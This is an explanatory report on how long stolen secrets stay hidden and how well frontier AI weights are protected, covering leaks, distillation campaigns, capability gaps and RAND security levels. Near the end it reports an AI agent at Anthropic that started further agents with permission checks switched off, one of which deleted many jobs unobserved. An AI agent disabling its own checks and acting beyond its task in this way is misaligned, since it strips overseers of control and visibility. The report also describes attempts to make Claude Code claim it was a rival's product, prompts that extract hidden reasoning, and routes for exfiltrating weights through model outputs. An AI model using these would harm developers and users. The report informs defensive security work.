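Source code can be more useful to attackers than to competitors. F5 makes equipment that manages internet traffic for large companies and governments. In October 2025 it disclosed a break-in that it had discovered in August. It said hackers working for a state had been in its network for a long time and had taken some of its source code and notes on flaws it had not yet fixed.

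| What outsiders obtained | When they first had it | When the public learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpMe, an NSA exploit | 2014 | 2021 | about 7 years |
| DoublePulsar, an NSA tool | March 2016 at the latest | May 2019, from Symantec's report on Buckeye | at least 3 years |
| CIA hacking tools | April 2016 | March 2017 | 11 months |
| Trenchant's exploit components | 2022 | October 2025 | about 3 years |
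| Symantec's source code | 2006 | January 2012 | 5 to 6 years |
| F5's source code | August 2025 at the latest | October 2025 | at least 2 months |

The CIA theft became public fastest because its purpose was to publish the files. Thieves who wanted to use or sell what they took generally stayed hidden for years. A state that stole a frontier model's weights would have strong reason to do the same.

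### How long undisclosed flaws last

Most estimates of how long secrets last come from a few famous cases or from experts' guesses, but there is better evidence on software flaws. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a government.

To include the flaws that were still secret when the study ended, RAND used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The method counts each flaw for as long as researchers could follow it. Suppose 10 out of 100 flaws become public in their first year, so 90 per cent stay secret. Researchers can follow only 50 of the remaining 90 for a second year, and 5 of those 50 become public, so 90 per cent of that group stay secret. The estimated share still secret after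 two years is 90 per cent of 90 per cent, or 81 per cent.

A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average life was 6.9 years, calculated by assuming that a surviving flaw's chance of becoming public stays the same from year to year. On that assumption, the chance is about 13 per cent a year and half the flaws become public within 4.8 years, close to the five years that the Pentagon's task force had guessed in 1970.

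RAND also measured how often outsiders independently found and published the flaws the group was holding. The share was 5.7 per cent in the median year and 40 per cent over the whole fourteen years. The yearly figure is lower than the hazard of 13 per cent partly because a median does not reflect how bad the worst years were, and partly because the group had held some of the flaws for only part of the year.

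Some people in the business disagreed with these numbers. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, as saying that they lasted about one year on average and never more than three. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. RAND could also see only what became public, so the study counted a flaw as still secret even if a rival government had privately found it, as may well happen between two intelligence agencies.

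Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and found that 12.7 per cent had come from two separate finders. The share was 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for its Android phone software. More than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

These percentages are not yearly rates, so they don't contradict RAND's 5.7 per cent. They are also higher partly because many people search popular browsers and phones for flaws, often for rewards. But a company usually fixes a flaw soon after hearing about it, which leaves a second finder less time than if the flaw had been kept secret.

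### What AI has changed

By 2026 AI models could find such flaws without human help, and maintainers of widely used software noticed the effect. Willy Tarreau, a developer who reads the Linux kernel's security mailing list, said it received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). The list was also getting duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before. In *Re*, Bagnall (2026) told other developers in May that perhaps a third of valid security bugs at Samba, which makes file-sharing software, were being reported more than once.

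Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked these impressions against a decade of public records. Software makers and researchers published 89,749 flaws between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among severe flaws of known age, those at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. In one case, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks of each other, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

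Experiments suggest that different models often find the same flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models produced 110 findings that still worked on the September 2026 version of Windows, covering 70 distinct flaws. Cheaper models can often repeat the discoveries of better ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files in which an AI had already found a flaw. Over repeated attempts, the models together found most of the flaws again, though no single attempt found nearly as many. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) ran a similar test on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. These last two tests were easier than a real search, because the models were told which files to examine.

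A hint now helps a searcher more than it did when Chinese physicists were reading old newspapers for clues to the hydrogen bomb. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) reports that a programmer gave AI agents a rough idea of what an unpublished flaw was about, and they found it. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public fix.

There seems to be no newer version of RAND's study, but the change can be estimated roughly. If the hazard for a privately held flaw has risen as much as reports of old, severe flaws have, the half-life would fall from 4.8 years to between five and ten months. That is probably too short for the flaws that agencies value most, which are presumably hard to find. The estimate also assumes that the hazard in 2025 was still what RAND measured for 2002 to 2016.

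Other evidence suggests a smaller change. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, although most list no tool. The models in the Windows test found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft had recently fixed. If software contains a vast number of flaws, two good searchers may still find different ones. Lbath and colleagues also found no clear change in how soon attacks follow disclosure.

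People who sell exploits already expect them to stay secret for less time. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a secret flaw in software that frontier models search heavily is no longer a true zero-day, because buyers must assume that somebody else will find it soon. Stockpiling exploits was already expensive. An earlier RAND study estimated that the American military would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to have at least five working cyber weapons. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) and co-author Jason Healey want the US government to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret.

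Nobody can rediscover a set of weights in this way, so AI affects their security indirectly. It can help defenders find and fix more of the flaws that a thief might use, but it can also help thieves look for those flaws.

### Signing keys that stay in their device

Root keys, a kind of cryptographic key, have the most encouraging record. Public-key cryptography also allows digital signatures, in which the owner signs a message with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Their authority ultimately rests on root keys, and the main browsers trust somewhat more than a hundred of them. A thief with a copy of a root's private key could impersonate almost any website.

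Certificate authorities keep each root key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally. Staff send the device data to sign and get back a signature. The key never comes out in readable form, and the device is designed to erase the key if someone forces it open. The authority usually keeps the device disconnected from any network and uses it a few times a year, to approve the lesser keys used for daily signing.

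Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a root key that the main browsers trusted. Some of these keys are old; the certificate authority GlobalSign created one in 1998. A hundred keys over fifteen years make 1,500 key-years without a known theft. If each key had faced more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the chance of no thefts in that time would have been less than 5 per cent. A theft could have escaped notice, but using a stolen key has been harder to hide since 2018, when Chrome began requiring new certificates to appear in public logs.

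Hardware that prevents a key from being copied does not stop an intruder from using it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, got its systems to sign more than 500 false certificates. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied the keys. Someone used one of the certificates to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt that September.

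In 2016 Microsoft created a cryptographic key for signing people in to its online services. It meant to retire the key in March 2021 but did not. In May 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was using a copy to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed odd activity in its mailboxes that June and told Microsoft. A US government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The key therefore stayed secret for at most seven years, and possibly much less.

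Some of the difference comes from what the keys are used for. A root key can be kept offline for most of the year, but a sign-in key has to work around the clock, so computers connected to the internet need access to it. Microsoft could still have kept its key in a security module and replaced it regularly.

Weights are even harder to guard than a sign-in key. A security module can hold a key because both the key and the calculation that uses it are small enough to fit inside the device. A frontier model fills the memory of many chips, which must read the weights repeatedly to produce each answer. The developer also has copies of the model on thousands of chips in several data centres, and its researchers need access to test and retrain it. Chips that encrypt weights while they are in use make them easier to guard, but this protection has to cover far more hardware than a single security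 module.

A thief who collects signatures, no matter how many, also learns practically nothing about the key that made them, whereas rivals can learn something about a model by training their own models on its answers (distillation).

Weights are easier to guard than these other secrets only because they are larger. A private key fits on a sheet of paper, and a thief can send it anywhere in an instant. Sending two terabytes of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, so a developer monitoring its network would have time to notice.

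## Leaks and imitation of AI models, 2022–2026

On 6 October 2022, somebody broke into the code repositories of Anlatan, the small company behind the NovelAI website, and took the weights of an image generator it had released to customers three days earlier. A download link soon appeared on the message board 4chan, and within days people were running the model on their own gaming computers. Free software for running such models already existed because Anlatan had built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that another company had published that August.

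Meta lost control of the weights of a language model in much the same way, although it had already given copies to outsiders. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted them on 4chan. The files totaled about 220 gigabytes, which would take roughly five hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not stop the weights from spreading. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

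In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. People noticed that its answers resembled those of models made by Mistral, a French AI company. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's source, which may be how Mistral traced it.

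| Model | Counted from | Weights leaked | Time | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | 3 October 2022, launch | 6 October 2022 | 3 days | Staff of a small company; no public count |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023, announcement | 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Meta staff and approved researchers, probably hundreds or more |
| Miqu | 27 September 2023, end of main training | 28 January 2024 | 4 months | Mistral staff and a few selected customers |

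The figure for LLaMA is a guess. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests by July 2023, but did not say how many it had approved in the first week.

None of these was a closed frontier model, and three famous leaks can't show how often weights leak, because they leave out every company that shared weights with a partner and never lost them. OpenAI's models, for example, have run in Microsoft's data centres for years without a known leak. But LLaMA and Miqu show that a licence or contract does little to protect a file once many outsiders have a copy.

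### Thefts that took something else

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024.

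The best-documented theft from an AI developer was at Google, where software engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for a year. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which evaded Google's monitoring. Meanwhile, he took a senior position at one Chinese technology company and founded another. Google discovered the main uploads only in late December 2023, about nineteen months after the first.

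The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training models, but did not include a finished model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) places the 2024 indictment in a longer series of American complaints about Chinese spying. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

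In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. By xAI's account, he copied them in late July, days before he resigned, and admitted it in a meeting in August, so the company detected the copying within weeks, much sooner than Google did. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because it alleged little about what OpenAI itself had done. Even when an employee takes files to a new employer, the employer may never use them.

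Outsiders may also have used a restricted model without stealing it. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, which the company had limited to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. An intruder with this kind of access can query the model until the company closes the account, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would keep working.

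### Closed frontier weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed frontier model's weights. None seems to have become public in the following year.

That is only moderately reassuring, because the thefts of hacking tools and source code in the previous section took between two months and seven years to become public, and models valuable enough to interest a foreign intelligence service have existed for only about four years. The record is therefore much better evidence about leaks by activists and careless customers, which become obvious once someone posts the file, than about spying.

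### How rivals catch up without stealing

AI companies have learned a great deal from research that their rivals published. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google described the transformer design, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. All eight researchers later left Google, and several founded AI companies.

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, taking their unpublished know-how with them. Anthropic launched its first public chatbot on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was one of the first rival models to match or beat GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its lead lasted about twelve months from release, or about nineteen months from the end of training. Neither figure measures how long secrecy alone would have lasted, because rivals also had to raise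 money and buy chips.

The secret behind OpenAI's next big advance lasted less time. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and published a graph showing that longer reasoning gave better answers. It did not publish the details, and it hid most of o1's reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a similar model that November. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, including the model's weights and a paper explaining how the company had trained it. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1.

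The first rival capability and public disclosure therefore came at the same time, a little over four months after OpenAI showed that such a model was possible. OpenAI had been working on the idea for longer. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q\*, which Reuters later linked to this line of research. Counted from that report, the gap was fourteen months.

DeepSeek got a hint from o1, as Soviet physicists did from Hiroshima, but DeepSeek already had the chips it needed to use the hint and did not have to build a new industry first. People dispute how much it also learned from the answers of American models, and the American and Chinese governments have since become involved in the dispute.

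### Training on a rival's answers

To distil a rival's model (the teacher), a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. A few thousand good examples can make a difference if the student is already capable. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on this method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

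Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from universities into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies short of chips because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it in training.

Developers commonly use distillation, mostly to make small, cheap versions of their own models, as DeepSeek did when it made six from R1. The practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing ones. Both companies accused Chinese developers of breaking those terms in early 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million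 of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had together extracted billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the case against each company.

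According to the advisory, the companies bought access through resellers known as transfer stations, which hid their identities, and spread their requests across pools of accounts. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies also accused MiniMax of trying to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

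Some of the requests were for the teacher model's reasoning, which can teach a student model more than the answer alone. Companies hide much of this reasoning, so DeepSeek allegedly asked models to imagine and write out the steps behind an answer they had already given.

The agencies recommended that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that wrongly suspected customers would have no way of knowing their answers were worse. But telling customers would also help distillers, who would then change accounts. A company that sells answers cannot entirely stop people from learning from them, and its best defence may be to keep its strongest model off the market.

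### The Chinese reply

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed a similar White House memo in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

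Chinese officials had made a more detailed defence in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials told them that some of the collection might be theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm promises.

The agencies were also cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to use American models.

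### How much distillation explains

The agencies claimed that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to the news site CyberScoop, which quoted the passage. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

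The advisory's evidence about DeepSeek's most famous models is weaker than it first appears. The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign helped train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. But nearly all the American models they listed as targets came out after R1. Claude 3.7, the earliest Claude model on the list, was released in February 2025, a month after R1. Only the GPT-4 variants were early enough to have helped with the original versions of R1 and V3, though DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and could have used the newer American models then. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that they had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in their training data contained some.

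The agencies also objected that the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out the cost of distilled data. The figure was misleading too because, as DeepSeek's own technical report had stated, it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The amount of text alone does not show how much distillation helps a developer. V3's first stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. But developers do most of their distillation in later stages, which use far less data and teach a model to reason, write programs and use tools. A small set of excellent examples may matter much more there. A company still has to train a capable model before those examples are of much use, just as East German industry had to be fairly advanced to benefit from stolen plans.

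In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of trying to steal proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Intelligence agencies later said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but K3 must have got most of its ability from earlier work, which may have included distillation from older models.

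K3 was also uneven, beating Fable 5 at designing web pages but doing much worse than the leading models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this pattern supports the accusation. A possible reason is that Fable 5's safeguards passed some sensitive requests to a weaker model, so a distiller could not easily copy its best work on them. But Chinese models had already tended to do worse on unfamiliar tests, and Moonshot may have put more effort into web design.

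Distillation has probably shortened the gap by months, most of all in reasoning and programming, but it is probably not the main reason the gap is small. American companies also caught up with one another's models within about a year, and nobody credits that mainly to distillation. As with the atomic spies, any estimate of its effect depends on guessing how fast the followers would have moved on their own.

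### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take the best open-weight or Chinese model on a given date and estimate how much earlier the best American models were about as good. The two comparisons give similar results because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score and repeats the comparison for every day in a period. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if random variation in the test results could plausibly explain the difference between their scores. From January to late May 2026, the average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average of three months.

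CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a method from school exam scoring, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The model's chance of succeeding at the task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), which is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in the same month, scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about fourteen times higher, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

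On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. It scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests. But on a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Developers can prepare their models for well-known tests, if only by training them on similar questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

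| Measured by | Date or period | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many tests | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 |
| CAISI | June 2026 release | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | June 2026 release | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 |
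| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

The figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found to be similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British estimate, which had been six to ten months at the start of 2025. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

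A rival can match a model at one valuable task long before it matches the model at everything. In July 2026, some people thought the gap had closed completely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in web-design tests by Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking.

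A four-month gap can also understate how long a new capability stays exclusive, because Epoch counts from the last day on which the matched model was still the best, not from its release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro surpassed it that November. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 slightly exceeded GPT-5's score in April 2026. That is a gap of about five months counting from November, but more than eight months counting from GPT-5's release.

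These comparisons all start from public releases, but companies have had some models for months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They also keep some of their best models from the public. In CAISI's test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 57 per cent of the possible steps, while GLM-5.2 completed 21 per cent. Someone who stole a model before its release could therefore gain a longer lead than the published gaps suggest.

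The gap may be growing again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and the crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which caused it, because the United States announced tighter chip restrictions only two months after the advisory.

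## How well model weights are guarded in December 2026

People who have studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic say that in December 2026 neither company could reliably stop a determined foreign government from getting its model weights, and Anthropic largely agrees. Most such judgements use a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

To build the scale, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably stop the class with the same number.

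| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up-to-date software and sensible passwords |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good commercial practice, such as encrypted storage |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Weights kept in few places, with tools that let staff use them but not copy them |
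| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Strict vetting, strong physical security and encryption while the weights are in use |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks and purpose-built hardware |

RAND also listed the ways someone might steal weights. It generally included only methods that it found someone had used in a real attack, though it relied on experts' word for a few. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND roughly averaged their answers. The levels are therefore informed guesses, and nobody has tested a level 5 data centre against a thousand-person spying operation.

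RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was years away, even for a company that started at once. Some of the hardware RAND wanted did not exist, such as a hardware security module for weights that would take in a question and give out only the answer. Level 5 also requires completely isolated networks for training and research, so a company would have to design its data centres around security from the start. A company that sells a chatbot also has to keep its models connected to customers day and night. RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

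### Research ideas are harder to lock up

A company that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose the methods it used to make them. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. Stealing them can save a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as its rivals to reach the same performance.

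Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but an insight is spread across code, documents, chat messages and many people's heads. An employee can give an insight away at a conference or leave it on a screen that a visitor can see. The study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight. Its experts thought many of the ways that exploit people rather than computers were highly feasible even for amateurs.

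Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up knowledge, as Los Alamos did for its technicians but not for senior physicists such as Klaus Fuchs. The lower levels call for ordinary precautions such as labelling sensitive documents and splitting up networks. At the top two levels, researchers might have to work in rooms shielded to stop electronic signals from escaping, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and conversations. These rules would disrupt research more than locking up a file does.

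A company might therefore choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That would make sense if the company worried most about someone misusing the finished model, but level 2 would do little to stop a rich rival from learning the methods and training its own model.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the results. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs, but not a skilled team working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

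Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as defences, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than RAND estimated.

Anthropic's own publications suggest that the rating is about right. The company has a separate standard, called ASL-3, for guarding its more capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the standard should protect weights against most attackers, and then listed those it does not cover:

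- government programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten other groups with government-like resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The last exclusion matters most for the comparison with RAND's scale. RAND put insiders in its third class of attackers, so Anthropic could fully meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3.

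Until May 2025 the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of its safety policy. The company widened the exclusion about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

Little had changed by August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, notes that governments with new attack methods were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could stop them. It also gave three reasons to expect protecting weights to get harder. Companies keep adding data centres, some with weaker security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences. And as companies make it harder to distil their models or exploit them in other ways, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

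Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate chapter of recommendations for all developers. When Anthropic introduced this version of the policy, the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations included RAND's security level 4.

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. It comes mainly from the two unnamed sources and Rosen's remarks, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

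Both companies are trying to improve. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Six weeks is long enough to fix known weaknesses but far too short to build an isolated data centre.

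The companies have also hired people who know how spies work. In August 2025 OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These physical measures probably do more to protect research ideas, which visitors can overhear or read off a screen, than to protect weights stored in a distant data centre.

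### Limiting who can reach the weights

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any request for access. Several of its other controls make a stolen password less useful. A thief would also need the employee's physical security key and a laptop that Anthropic manages. Requests for sensitive operations must come from an approved network, and staff with special privileges have to log in again every hour.

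These rules work best against outsiders. An insider already has the key and the laptop, so the second employee's approval matters much more. Constantin quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and probably will again. The company also warned that governments and competitors could pressure staff after they join, which a background check at hiring can't rule out.

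AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, now need supervision too. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made it start further agents with their permission checks switched off. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem, though its monitoring still did not cover every employee on such systems. Nobody has suggested that the agents touched any weights, but checking staff carefully is less useful if their software can act unobserved.

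### Slowing the file on its way out

Since it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the sensitive parts of its network, so that a thief would need longer to send out a file as large as the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

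The company can't set the limit below what its customers need. One token of text takes up about four bytes, so if a single copy of the model writes 10,000 tokens a second across all users, its answers come to 40 kilobytes a second. Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take about 290 days, even if the thief replaced every answer with a piece of the file, which customers would notice immediately.

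Large companies run many copies of a model, though. A thief who controlled 100 of them could have each send a different hundredth of the file, which would cut the 290 days to about three. The thief could also shrink the file by rounding off its numbers, which would make the model slightly worse. A company therefore has to monitor the total data leaving its machines as well as limit how much each one sends. It also needs guards at the door, because a disk that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket.

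### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Companies can easily encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent between machines. But a chip ordinarily has to compute with decrypted weights, and an intruder who controls the computer during that time can copy them from its memory.

Engineers have developed confidential computing to close this gap. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what software the machine is running. A separate server checks the statement and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is on an approved list. The weights are then readable only inside a protected area that the computer's administrator cannot see into. Nvidia builds a version of this into its recent AI chips.

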